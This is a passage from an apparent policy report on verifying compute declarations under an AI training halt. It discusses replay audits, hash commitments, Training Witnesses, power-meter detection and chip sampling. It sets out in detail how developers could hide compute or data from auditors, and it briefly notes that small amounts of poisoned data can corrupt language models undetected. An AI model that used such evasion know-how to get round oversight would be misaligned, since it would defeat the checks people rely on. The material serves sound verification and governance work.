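These choices can matter a lot for synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a project that used 16,044 chip-hours to develop and produce a synthetic collection of texts, of which only 6,145 went into the final version. Assuming 20% utilisation, producing the final version took 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP and the whole project took 1.1 × 10^22, just above the approval threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Because the researchers published the collection, a developer using it could leave out all of this compute under the EU guidelines. These figures exclude the project's 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran on someone else's machines.

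The researchers also divide the cost of the collection among the four models they trained on it. This is sensible for a budget, but under a halt it would let a developer reduce the declared size of each run by training more models.

In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a more capable "teacher". Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 had learned. The EU guidelines would allow the same omission. Erben and colleagues would count the computing that a finished teacher uses to produce its answers, but not the computing used to train it. A halt could solve part of the problem by requiring developers to name the teacher in each declaration and show that its training was lawful. The authority would still have to decide how large a run to allow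 with a very capable teacher, because the student's FLOP count would be a poor measure of what it had learned.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well, can no longer be treated as a small addition to pre-training. *EngGPT2* (2026), which counts the compute for each phase of training an open model, reports a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Everything after pre-training took a small share of that total, and the final phase of fine-tuning took less than 1%. For Beam, by contrast, reinforcement learning occupied about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip time of pre-training, so a declaration that covered only pre-training would leave out most of the chip time.

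Neither formula fits this phase well. For every chip that adjusted Beam's parameters, about four or five others generated the model's attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, not six, and the chips run far below their peak speed because they are mostly waiting for data from memory. An auditor who applied the utilisation from pre-training to all 10,500 chips would probably greatly overestimate the total. The developer should therefore declare generation and training separately.

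Itemised figures also let an auditor check for inconsistencies. *EngGPT2* reports that one training phase used about 2,000 chip-hours and took about 20 hours on up to 512 chips. Running all 512 chips for 20 hours would use 10,240 chip-hours. The phase may have used fewer chips for much of that time, but an auditor would want to see the job records.

Developers can also build a new model from existing ones, for example by averaging their parameters. The European Commission would count the compute used for all of them. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for practical reasons, though they admit that a developer could use this to hide compute. Under a halt, a developer could train ten models with 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP each and combine them. The total would be nine times the limit, but the combined model would fall below the limit if only the largest were counted.

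### Sparse models and low-precision arithmetic

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. The formula takes the smaller number, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) also uses it to estimate compute for such models. Using the larger number would make Beam's total 21 times too high. The auditor can check which number is right from the model's design, which specifies how many experts handle each token.

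Utilisation figures from dense models don't apply to mixture-of-experts models, because the chips have to send data back and forth between experts. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) cites a case in which this lowered utilisation from 32.5% to 27.9%. An auditor who assumed the higher figure would have overestimated the compute from the hardware by 16%.

The number format matters more, because chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the developer of the invented run had trained in 8-bit format at 40% utilisation, its chips would have performed about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days. The EU guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its format. When a machine uses several formats and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest, which gives the highest total. An auditor would have to confirm the format from the code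 and the machine records, since a false entry could hide half the compute.

### Which rules would suit a halt

The EU's exceptions make sense for a law that sorts models into categories. They are riskier under a halt because developers could use each one to avoid counting some of their computing. The wider approach of Casper and colleagues is safer, with a change to its exemption for work that only reduces risks to society. That exemption would be hard to apply when safety research is itself a reason for granting permits. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may present ordinary work as safety work, and would require an auditable justification. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions altogether, since techniques that make a model safer can also make it more capable.

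An authority could ask for two totals. The first would include all the operations the chips performed for the project, so that the auditor could reconcile it with the hardware. The second would include only the operations that the permit limits. The declaration would explain each difference between them on its own line. The auditor could then check the arithmetic without deciding what the treaty ought to count.

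The EU's permitted error is less suited to a halt. Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and they must record their assumptions and the uncertainty. The European Commission allows this much error because developers may have to estimate before training ends. For the invented run, the true figure could be from 4.2 to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The whole range is far above the AI Act's threshold, so the error would not change how the law treats the model. Under a halt, however, an error of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in either direction would be enough compute for eighteen runs at the limit set by Scher and colleagues.

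A worked example in the guidelines shows where such errors come from. The Commission takes 370,000 H100 chip-hours from a model's documentation, assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 38% to 43% utilisation reported for Llama 3.1, the result would be 5.0 to 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's estimate is adequate as an illustration but not reliable enough for an auditor to sign.

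The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, an introduction to the rules, states that the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Voluntary disclosure is no more exact. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much developers publish, and its guidance, quoted in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), asks for training compute to one significant figure. A published figure of "6 × 10^25" could therefore mean anything from 5.5 to 6.5 × 10^25.

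### Evidence from outside the developer

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. An auditor would have to assemble the evidence from other organisations' records, most of which are kept for commercial reasons.

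| Declared figure | Outside evidence | How precise it is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100 chips | Delivery records with serial numbers, then a count on site | Close to exact | Whether the chips worked on this run |
| 90 days, or 43 million chip-hours | Cloud invoices and usage records | To the billing unit, often an hour or less | How hard the chips worked |
| Start and end dates | Electricity meter readings | Usually to the day, if the run dominates the site | What the chips were calculating |
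| 40% utilisation | Step times measured by the auditor | A few per cent, if the code is genuine | Whether the run used the same code |
| 500 billion parameters | None; the auditor counts them in the model file | Exact | Whether it is the right model |
| 20 trillion tokens | None | Depends on the developer's records | Most of the question |

Cloud records are the most useful of these. Providers already log the type and number of chips, the hours, the network connections and the power draw for billing and for running the service. Ansari rates this evidence as usable today. Its main weakness is coverage, since one provider's records don't show what a customer does elsewhere, and a developer that owns its data centre has no cloud records. A provider that is also a large investor in the developer may not be independent.

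An invoice is better evidence of how long chips were reserved than of how much computing they did, because a customer that reserves 20,000 chips for 90 days may have to pay for them even when they are idle. The auditor can still use the amount paid as a check. If the hypothetical run should have cost about $86 million, payments of $130 million would need an explanation. Casper and colleagues point out that spending is an especially helpful measure when a developer buys answers from another company's model, because the developer may know what it paid but not how much computing the answers took.

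For a developer with its own machines, delivery records replace the invoice and set a ceiling on the compute it could have used. If the manufacturer delivered 20,000 H100s, those chips could have performed at most 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit format over 90 days. That is more than two and a half times the declared total, so the ceiling would rule out only a very large understatement. The ceiling would also be too low if the developer had rented more chips or bought more second-hand.

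Electricity meters are a good way to tell when a large cluster was busy. If each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the invented run would draw 28 megawatts and use about 60 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. Another 2,000 chips would add 6 gigawatt-hours, which a billing meter would show clearly if nothing else were running at the site. In a data centre shared with other customers, the increase might be indistinguishable from normal variation in their electricity use.

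Converting electricity into FLOP is much less reliable. Beam's utilisation fell from 21% in pre-training to 7.7% in later training on very long texts. If the chips drew similar power in both phases, a conversion based on pre-training would overstate the later phase's FLOP almost threefold. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false positive rate for detecting training this way. An auditor could use the meter to challenge a declared date or chip count, but not to confirm a FLOP total to within 5%.

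The chips could provide a more direct count. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory use and power. Their readings would include recalculated intermediate results, so they could exceed the figure from the model even if the developer was honest. Engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and software with access to the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest form of on-chip metering against cheating. Chips with tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough.

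The auditor can establish the number of parameters from the finished model. In 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 500 billion parameters should fill about 1,000 gigabytes. The auditor can also check the number of chips and the hours against outside records, but there are no such records for the token count. Since the usual measure of utilisation depends on that count, an error in it can go unnoticed in both calculations. To find one, the auditor has to examine the training data and the records of how the developer used them.

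## Checking the declared training data

No outside organisation counts a developer's tokens, so an auditor has to start from the developer's own records and test them. In the most developed method, the developer commits to its data and intermediate results in a form that it cannot change later. The auditor then repeats randomly chosen steps of the run to check whether they give the recorded results. Researchers have repeated steps exactly on models with up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the 500-billion-parameter model in the invented declaration.

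### Committing to the data and the run

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer that gives the auditor a hash of its training data before the run has made a hash commitment. The hash reveals nothing useful about the data, but the developer cannot later pass off different data as the original.

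The auditor would need all 20 trillion tokens to check a single hash of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each batch of data, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The developer can then prove that a batch is one of the invented run's 1.25 million by showing the auditor only that batch and about 21 hashes.

The developer has to fix more than the data in advance. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes that the developer publish a combined hash of the data, the starting parameters and a full description of the training procedure, including the random seeds that determine the order of the batches. During the run, the developer also saves and hashes checkpoints, which are copies of the training state. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a checkpoint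 must contain the model, the running averages that the training software uses to adjust the parameters, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. Otherwise, the auditor could not continue from it exactly as the developer did.

Each entry in the log contains the hash of the entry before it. Changing one entry would therefore change every later hash, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains. An auditor can follow this chain from start to finish, recompute the hash of the data and confirm that the first and last entries match the starting parameters and the finished model. These checks take little computation, but they only show that nobody has altered the log since the developer wrote it, not that the original entries were true.

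One way to prevent this is to have someone else write the log. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that runs the training for the developer, hashes the data, settings and finished model, and signs the resulting record. Developers can't run their own code on it, which protects the record but would be a poor fit for a frontier developer whose engineers keep changing the training code. The prototype also handles only simple tasks such as classifying images. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a signed training record should cover, including versions of the data and code, the type of chip, the start and end times, and the hash of the finished model. It adds that integrity checks cannot rule out hidden bad behaviour in the model.

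### Drawing and repeating steps

After the last step, the developer seals the log by giving the auditor its final hash. Nobody chooses which steps to check until then, because a developer that could predict the choice would only need to do those steps honestly. To make the choice, Xia and colleagues would use the first random number to appear after the sealing from a public service that publishes them at regular intervals.

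Suppose the draw selects step 812,345 and the developer saved a checkpoint at step 812,000. In a procedure called replay, the auditor loads that checkpoint, fetches the next 345 batches, confirms that their hashes are in the log, and runs the committed code on them. The step passes if the resulting parameters match those the developer recorded for step 812,345.

Xia and colleagues tested the procedure on fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. On a model with 7 billion parameters, a random audit found a false entry about the size of an update, and checks aimed at particular steps found false error figures and skipped updates.

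The researchers also tried to save work by focusing on steps with unusual figures in the log. These steps included 9 of the 15 in which they had changed the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters), but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the method shortened the audit by 49% and 67% for two kinds of learning-rate change, but lengthened it by 38% for skipped updates. The savings are optimistic because the researchers set the sample sizes knowing which steps they had altered. An auditor could use unusual figures to add some checks, but should still choose most steps at random.

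### Why a tolerance is necessary

Even an honest developer's training steps may not replay exactly. Chips round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010. A chip adds many numbers in parallel, and their order can change with the timing, the software and the type of chip.

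One solution is to force the chips to use a fixed order. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps this way, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that a fixed order adds 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. But when developers split individual calculations across several chips, as they often do with very large models, the available fixed-order settings cut communication speed between chips by 64% to 89%. Even with a fixed order, an auditor who replayed the work on different hardware could get different results.

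The alternative is to accept small differences. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on them by repeating honest training on several kinds of chip and measuring how much the results vary. It compares gradients, the calculated adjustments to the parameters, because differences are easier to see there than in the parameters themselves. With the training settings unchanged, the limit wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. At a rate of 0.5%, an auditor who replayed 1,250 steps would expect about six false alarms, so a single mismatch could not justify an adverse opinion. The auditor would have to repeat the step, preferably on the developer's type of chip, and investigate if the mismatch persisted.

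A loose tolerance also makes cheating harder to detect. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) measured a replayed segment's error as the distance between its end point and the recorded result, as a share of how far the parameters had moved during the segment. For one type of model, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84%, depending on how much the verifier's own honest replays had varied. One partly fabricated segment passed because its error was 58% and the tolerance was 65%. A permitting authority should therefore approve the tolerance before the run, along with the rest of the measurement plan.

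### From proof-of-learning to Training Witnesses

Replaying recorded steps goes back to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer saved frequent copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the verifier repeated some of the steps between them, starting with those that had changed the parameters most. Storing the checkpoints took a lot of space. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that keeping every checkpoint of a model with only 500,000 parameters would take 3.8 gigabytes. Later researchers showed that a forger could do less work than honest training requires and still produce records that passed the check.

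In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which checks a model for traces of its declared data. Language models temporarily remember recent examples better than older ones, so a checkpoint should perform unusually well on the batches logged just before it. The test is fairly fast. But Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show every expected trace of the declared data and still have learned from other data. For a halt, undeclared extra data are a more serious problem than missing data.

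Training Witnesses, published in September 2026, combines a quick check of every step with occasional replays. At each step, the software records a hash of the batch, a hash of the training software's running averages, and fingerprints of the parameters before and after the update. To make a fingerprint, it multiplies each table of parameters by a much smaller, fixed table of random numbers and hashes the result. Liu and Sharma prove that a forger can avoid changing the fingerprint only by altering many parameters at once, which makes the change easier to catch in a replay. After recording a step, the software uses the record to generate a random number that determines whether to replay that step immediately. In the main tests, it replayed 1% of steps.

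The replay runs on the developer's own chips and produces a signed certificate. An auditor can check the certificate on an ordinary processor instead of a cluster of AI chips, without storing the whole certificate. The auditor can also check whether a particular passage was in the training data, but the search compares exact sequences of tokens, so it would miss a paraphrase or translation.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It detected substituted, added and removed text almost every time, at levels that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. Choi and colleagues' method did not reliably detect additions. On a model with 100 million parameters, Liu and Sharma also tried to change the model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and the system detected every change that had a meaningful effect. But they spread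 the altered text evenly over the run, and the same amount of text concentrated in fewer steps would be harder to detect.

For the model with 2 billion parameters, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. If training time increased by the same proportion in the invented run, its 90 days would become 107 and its $86 million cost would rise by about $16 million, considerably more than the estimated cost of a high-assurance audit. The increase might be quite different on 20,000 chips, since Liu and Sharma's main measurements used two.

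The system's most important assumption is that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate the program that signs the records. The program runs on the developer's machines, and only scrambled code protects its secret keys. Liu and Sharma describe its security as an engineering assumption. They mainly want to make published research more trustworthy, and the assumption may be reasonable for a scientist competing for a place on a leaderboard. It is much weaker for a developer with the support of an intelligence agency. In principle, a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the scrambled code, but this would be slower.

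Liu and Sharma also assume that the verifier has the starting parameters and that the developer has hidden nothing in them. Each run gets only one attempt, and abandoning it counts as failure. Otherwise, a developer could keep retrying until the verifier replayed none of its false steps. Reflection AI restarted its Beam run 103 times, so a frontier developer would need a way to continue the same record after a crash.

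### Cost, scale and trust compared

Su and colleagues use a committee instead of a protected program. The developer pays a deposit, trains the model and commits to its records, and the committee replays random sections of the training. If a section fails, the developer loses money. The system detected every attack the researchers tried, including one designed to stay within the tolerance, and it still worked when they saved only one checkpoint every 2,000 steps. It added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the work of setting the tolerance. The researchers designed the system for further training of existing models, and it depends on an honest majority in the committee. A treaty could give committee seats to auditors from several countries, but all of them would need access to the developer's data.

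SciCheck requires the most computation relative to the run it checks. The verifier first trains a reference model, mainly to learn what honest training looks like, which brings the total to 1.5 to 2.3 times the computation of a full retraining. Replaying training steps took less than 1.5 seconds per submission and accounted for most of the detection, since no statistical test could distinguish a partly fabricated run from an honest one. An auditor could therefore learn more from replaying steps than from studying the developer's training curves. The largest model in the experiments had 500,000 parameters, a millionth of the number in the invented run.

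A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer mathematically prove a statement without showing the auditor the data or model behind it. This would solve much of the confidentiality problem, but generating the proofs takes enormous computing power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) traces proofs of training back to Garg and colleagues, whose 2023 work used very simple models. A successor called Kaizen made it easier to combine proofs over many steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one step for a small image-recognition network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduced this to between 17 and 31 seconds a step by proving changes to only a small set of added parameters. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving an entire run would multiply the computing it needs by about 500,000.

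Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by having the developer prove how well the finished model performs rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the test texts. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes such proofs about the result from proofs that every update followed the rules. Only the second kind would be enough for a training run declaration, because models trained on different data can get the same score.

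Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that full proofs could become practical in about three years. The developer would repeat each selected step on ordinary chips and prove only a random sample of the calculations in it. A device belonging to the auditor would record hashes of the traffic between machines, so the developer could not invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The proof could also carry a running total of FLOP and fail if the total exceeded the permitted amount. The researchers estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. But the scheme is still a blueprint with thirteen open problems, and it doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both of which Reflection AI used for Beam.

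| Method | Largest test | Cost | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The signing program on the developer's machines |
| OVIG, Su and colleagues | Further training of existing language and image models | 14.3% more computing, plus setting the tolerance | Most of the committee |
| SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times a full retraining | The verifier |
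| Zero-knowledge proofs, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters | 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step | The cryptography |
| Zero-knowledge blueprint, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None | 2% to 10% of the training cost (estimate) | The cryptography and the device recording the traffic |

Training Witnesses is the closest to practical use, but its central assumption is the least suitable for a halt. An auditor could remove that assumption by replaying the steps independently, which would require access to the data and more chips.

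### How many steps to replay

Suppose the auditor replays each step with probability *p*, and the developer has altered *k* steps. If replaying an altered step always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The same reasoning applies to any random audit sample. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of it by replaying ten segments from runs in which 10% of the training was fabricated. The formula predicts that at most 35% of such runs escape detection, but between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model.

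Each step in the invented run uses 16 million tokens. The table shows the chance of catching the developer if it secretly changed the data in some steps. The last row gives the cost of the chip time at two dollars an hour.

| Altered steps | Tokens affected | Replay 0.1% | Replay 1% | Replay 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 63 | 1 billion | 6% | 47% | 96% |
| 300 | 4.8 billion | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
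| 3,000 | 48 billion | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| **Cost of replay** | | **$86,000** | **$860,000** | **$4.3 million** |

Replay is therefore a good way to check the token count. If the developer had used 30 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion and spread the extra tokens evenly over the run, every step would be wrong and a single replay would reveal it. The 18,000 checks needed to detect a diversion of 10^22 FLOP also look affordable, at about $1.2 million.

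These costs apply only if the auditor can start directly at each selected step, which requires a checkpoint for every one. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the invented model would take up 7 terabytes, and saving one after every step would require almost nine million terabytes. If the developer saved one every 1,000 steps, the auditor would have to repeat all the steps from the last checkpoint before the selected step. Checking 1,250 random steps would then mean repeating about 37% of the run, which would cost $32 million. The auditor would catch more cheating, since the steps in between would also be checked, but few clients would pay for it.

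Choosing steps during the run would avoid most of this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping the parameters from the latest 100 steps, which would take 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. In the invented run, 100 steps last about ten minutes, so the auditor would have to request a step within that time. The auditor would also need to make an independent random draw for each step to decide whether to check it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if the number of checks is fixed, a developer that has seen the last one knows it can cheat for the rest of the run.

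Random replay can also easily miss a large change that the developer has packed into very few recorded steps. Such a change would probably stand out by its size or the time it took, so an auditor should always replay the largest updates and the slowest steps as well as the random ones.

### When a small dataset matters

At a replay rate of 0.1%, a developer could train on a billion undeclared tokens with a 94% chance of escaping detection. That is only 0.005% of the data and would usually make little difference to the total compute, but it could greatly change what the model can do. For example, if an authority permitted a medical model on condition that its developer left out research on dangerous viruses, a billion tokens could hold a great deal of that research. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of harmful examples needed to corrupt a language model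 stays nearly constant as training runs grow. In larger runs, those examples make up a smaller share of the data and are harder to find by random replay.

The auditor would need to replay about 4.6% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 63 altered steps. This would cost $4 million and occupy all 20,000 chips for about four days. If only one step were altered, the auditor would need to replay 95% of the run to have the same chance of catching it.

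A higher replay rate makes more sense in the phases where small datasets have the most influence. An auditor could replay all of a final fine-tuning phase as small as the one in *EngGPT2*, while sampling the long first phase at 0.1%. This would not protect against a small amount of forbidden data in pre-training, but it would stop the developer from using such data in the final phase, where doing so is easiest. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates much of the data during training. The developer can commit to the tasks beforehand but can only hash the model's attempts after they exist.

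### What a match does not show

If every selected step matches, the auditor has good evidence that the developer used the committed data in the declared way, apart from changes too small to detect. But the auditor can't tell from a match what the data contain. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful committed data from what their method covers, because a step that uses such data replays perfectly. Somebody would have to examine the data separately. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample and proving that it flags less than an agreed share, but this check is only as good as the classifier, and a sample could easily miss a small collection of dangerous texts.

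A match also doesn't show that the developer obtained the data lawfully, because a pirated copy of a book has the same hash as an identical copy from the publisher. To check lawfulness, the auditor would need licences, purchase records and the dates when the developer collected material from websites. For synthetic data, the auditor would also need evidence of which model generated it.

The auditor must also know where the run began and ended. Even if the starting parameters came from an earlier, undeclared run, every later step could replay correctly. For a run that starts from scratch, the auditor can prevent this by choosing the random seed that generates the starting parameters. The selected steps must also belong to one unbroken chain that leads to the declared model. SciCheck does not yet enforce this, so a developer could submit the records of one run and the model from another.

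Even an unbroken chain covers training only up to the last recorded step. A developer can copy the finished model and continue training it in another data centre, and every log entry would still be true. If the developer later released that version, the auditor could see that its hash differed from the committed one. But the auditor could not detect a version kept for internal use from the records of the declared run.

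## Looking for training runs that were not declared

An auditor cannot find an undeclared run by sampling steps from a declared one, however many steps they sample. To check that the declarations are complete, the auditor has to start from evidence that exists whether or not a run was declared, such as the chips, the electricity they used, the payments for them and the people who worked with them.

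### Testing for what is missing

Company auditors have the same difficulty with debts. Most companies would like to look richer than they are, so auditors who check assets worry mainly about overstatement. They pick entries from the company's books and check that each asset exists, for example by finding the lorry in the yard. That does not work for debts, because a company that wants to look richer leaves bills out of its books, so the auditor has no entry to check.

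ISA 500, the IAASB's standard on audit evidence, has long used unpaid bills to explain how to search for items missing from the records. Checking the recorded bills doesn't reveal missing ones, so auditors look at supplier statements, delivery notes that match no invoice, and payments made after the year ended. If a company pays in January for goods that arrived in December, the debt belonged in December's accounts.

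A developer under a compute limit also gains by underreporting, so its auditor would likewise have to start from outside records and check whether the declaration accounts for them. The auditor could use cloud invoices in place of supplier statements and chip shipment records in place of delivery notes. The equivalent of a late payment would be a new model that appears months later and that no declared run explains. Unlike an unpaid bill, however, an undeclared run has no creditor who will eventually reveal it by asking for payment.

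### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, the auditor tries to work out what all of a developer's chips were used for, not just those in the declared run. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the aim is to show that the chip-hours left unverified are too few for a violation.

The auditor first lists every chip that the developer and its subsidiaries owned or rented, and when they had it, then checks the list against delivery records, leases, cloud contracts and an on-site count. Multiplying chips by hours gives the total capacity in chip-hours. The auditor then subtracts the chip-hours for each use the developer has evidence of, and investigates the remainder.

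Suppose that the developer of the invented run controls 100,000 H100s for a whole year. That is 876 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. The accounts for the year might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering users' requests | 560 | Request logs, sales records |
| Experiments too small to need approval | 120 | Job records |
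| Idle or under repair | 109 | Electricity meters, repair records |
| The declared run | 43.2 | The audited declaration |
| Unexplained | 43.8 | None |
| **Total** | **876** | |

The developer has accounted for 95% of its capacity, but the remaining 5% is about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to repeat the entire declared run.

A percentage is even less suitable as a materiality level here than for a single run, because the base is much larger. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which is only 0.08% of this developer's yearly capacity. The whole fleet could reach it in seven hours, and 80 chips could reach it in a year. If the developer had a million chips, the auditor would have to account for more than 99.99% of the chips' time. The auditor therefore has to apply the same fixed limit to the whole fleet as to a single run.

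No estimate of FLOP is accurate to 0.08%, so the auditor should count chip-hours instead. Baker and colleagues note that the industry already bills by the chip-hour, and that electricity meters on each server's power supply could measure chip-hours. Some chip-hours will always be unaccounted for, and the auditor would have to judge which of them matter. Thousands of linked chips with no recorded job on the same weekend deserve more attention than the same number of chip-hours in scattered gaps of a few minutes.

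### Checking the uses that the auditor subtracts

A false entry in the accounts can hide an undeclared training run by making the remainder smaller. In the example, answering users takes up 560 million chip-hours. If the developer overstated this by 1%, it could hide 5.6 million chip-hours, enough for about eight runs at the limit. To find undeclared training, the auditor therefore has to check a great deal of other work too.

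Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with measuring devices outside the chips:

- The auditor works out how many chip-hours the declared work would have needed if the developer had done it efficiently, and counts only those as explained.
- The auditor estimates the operations performed from the electricity used, and limits how much recalculation the developer may claim.
- The auditor compares the pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

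Assuming high efficiency makes it harder to hide spare capacity, but it can also make an honest developer look guilty. If the auditor assumed 50% utilisation for the declared run, the run would account for only 33.7 million of its 43.2 million chip-hours. The other 9.5 million would look unexplained, even though the developer had hidden nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficiency that developers can achieve in practice, and helping less efficient developers reach it. They expect considerable error whichever efficiency the auditor assumes. They think such measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share, but a ban at 10^24 FLOP cannot tolerate one.

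A power meter can help identify training at a site where the developer says there is none. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that looks for this rhythm in the electricity supply of a whole data centre. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective way of hiding that the researchers found, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a day. Hiding runs this way would also take about two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

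These results come from simulated data centres in which the run to be detected took 90% of the power available for AI work. The method might miss a much smaller run beside a large legitimate workload. It also responds to other work with a similar rhythm, and it cannot distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one. With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window, an auditor who treated every alarm separately would get about three false alarms a day at each site. The meter is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for reaching an opinion. Its main advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's chips or software.

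An auditor could rerun a random sample of ordinary users' requests and check that the declared model gives the recorded answers. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the requests would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing them. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, since the requests may contain medical records or state secrets. The developer could delete the stored requests after a few days if the auditor found nothing wrong, or large customers could keep their own logs and produce them when the auditor asked.

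Another possibility is to make the chips that serve users less suitable for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing them into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text but not the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. This would prevent thousands of chips from joining in one run, but it would not be enough to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach that in about seven and a half months.

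### Sampling the chips

Most proposals for finding undeclared runs go back to Shavit (2023). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that inspectors sample the chips rather than the developer's list of runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints.

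An inspector would choose chips at random and read the saved model copies. The developer would have to produce the record of a training run that led to each copy, and the two sides would check the record by repeating some of the training. A copy that matched no declared run would be evidence of an undeclared one. Both sides could work with hashes, so the inspector would not need to see the model.

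The number of chips the inspector needs to sample depends on how the developer spread the work. If a run of 10^24 FLOP used 2,000 of the fleet's 100,000 chips, it would take about two weeks, and a sample of 149 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one that took part. If the same run used 80 chips for a year, the inspector would need to sample about 3,700 for the same chance. If it used the whole fleet for seven hours, any chip could reveal it, but only if that chip had saved a copy during those hours. The scheme therefore needs frequent copies as well as a large enough sample.

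Shavit's scheme also needs a complete list of chips to sample from, so it includes monitoring of the chip supply chain. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use in 2023. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments had no way to locate some of them. Shavit acknowledges that these chips set a lower limit on the size of run the scheme can detect. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips could withstand a determined state, and millions of chips might have to be replaced.

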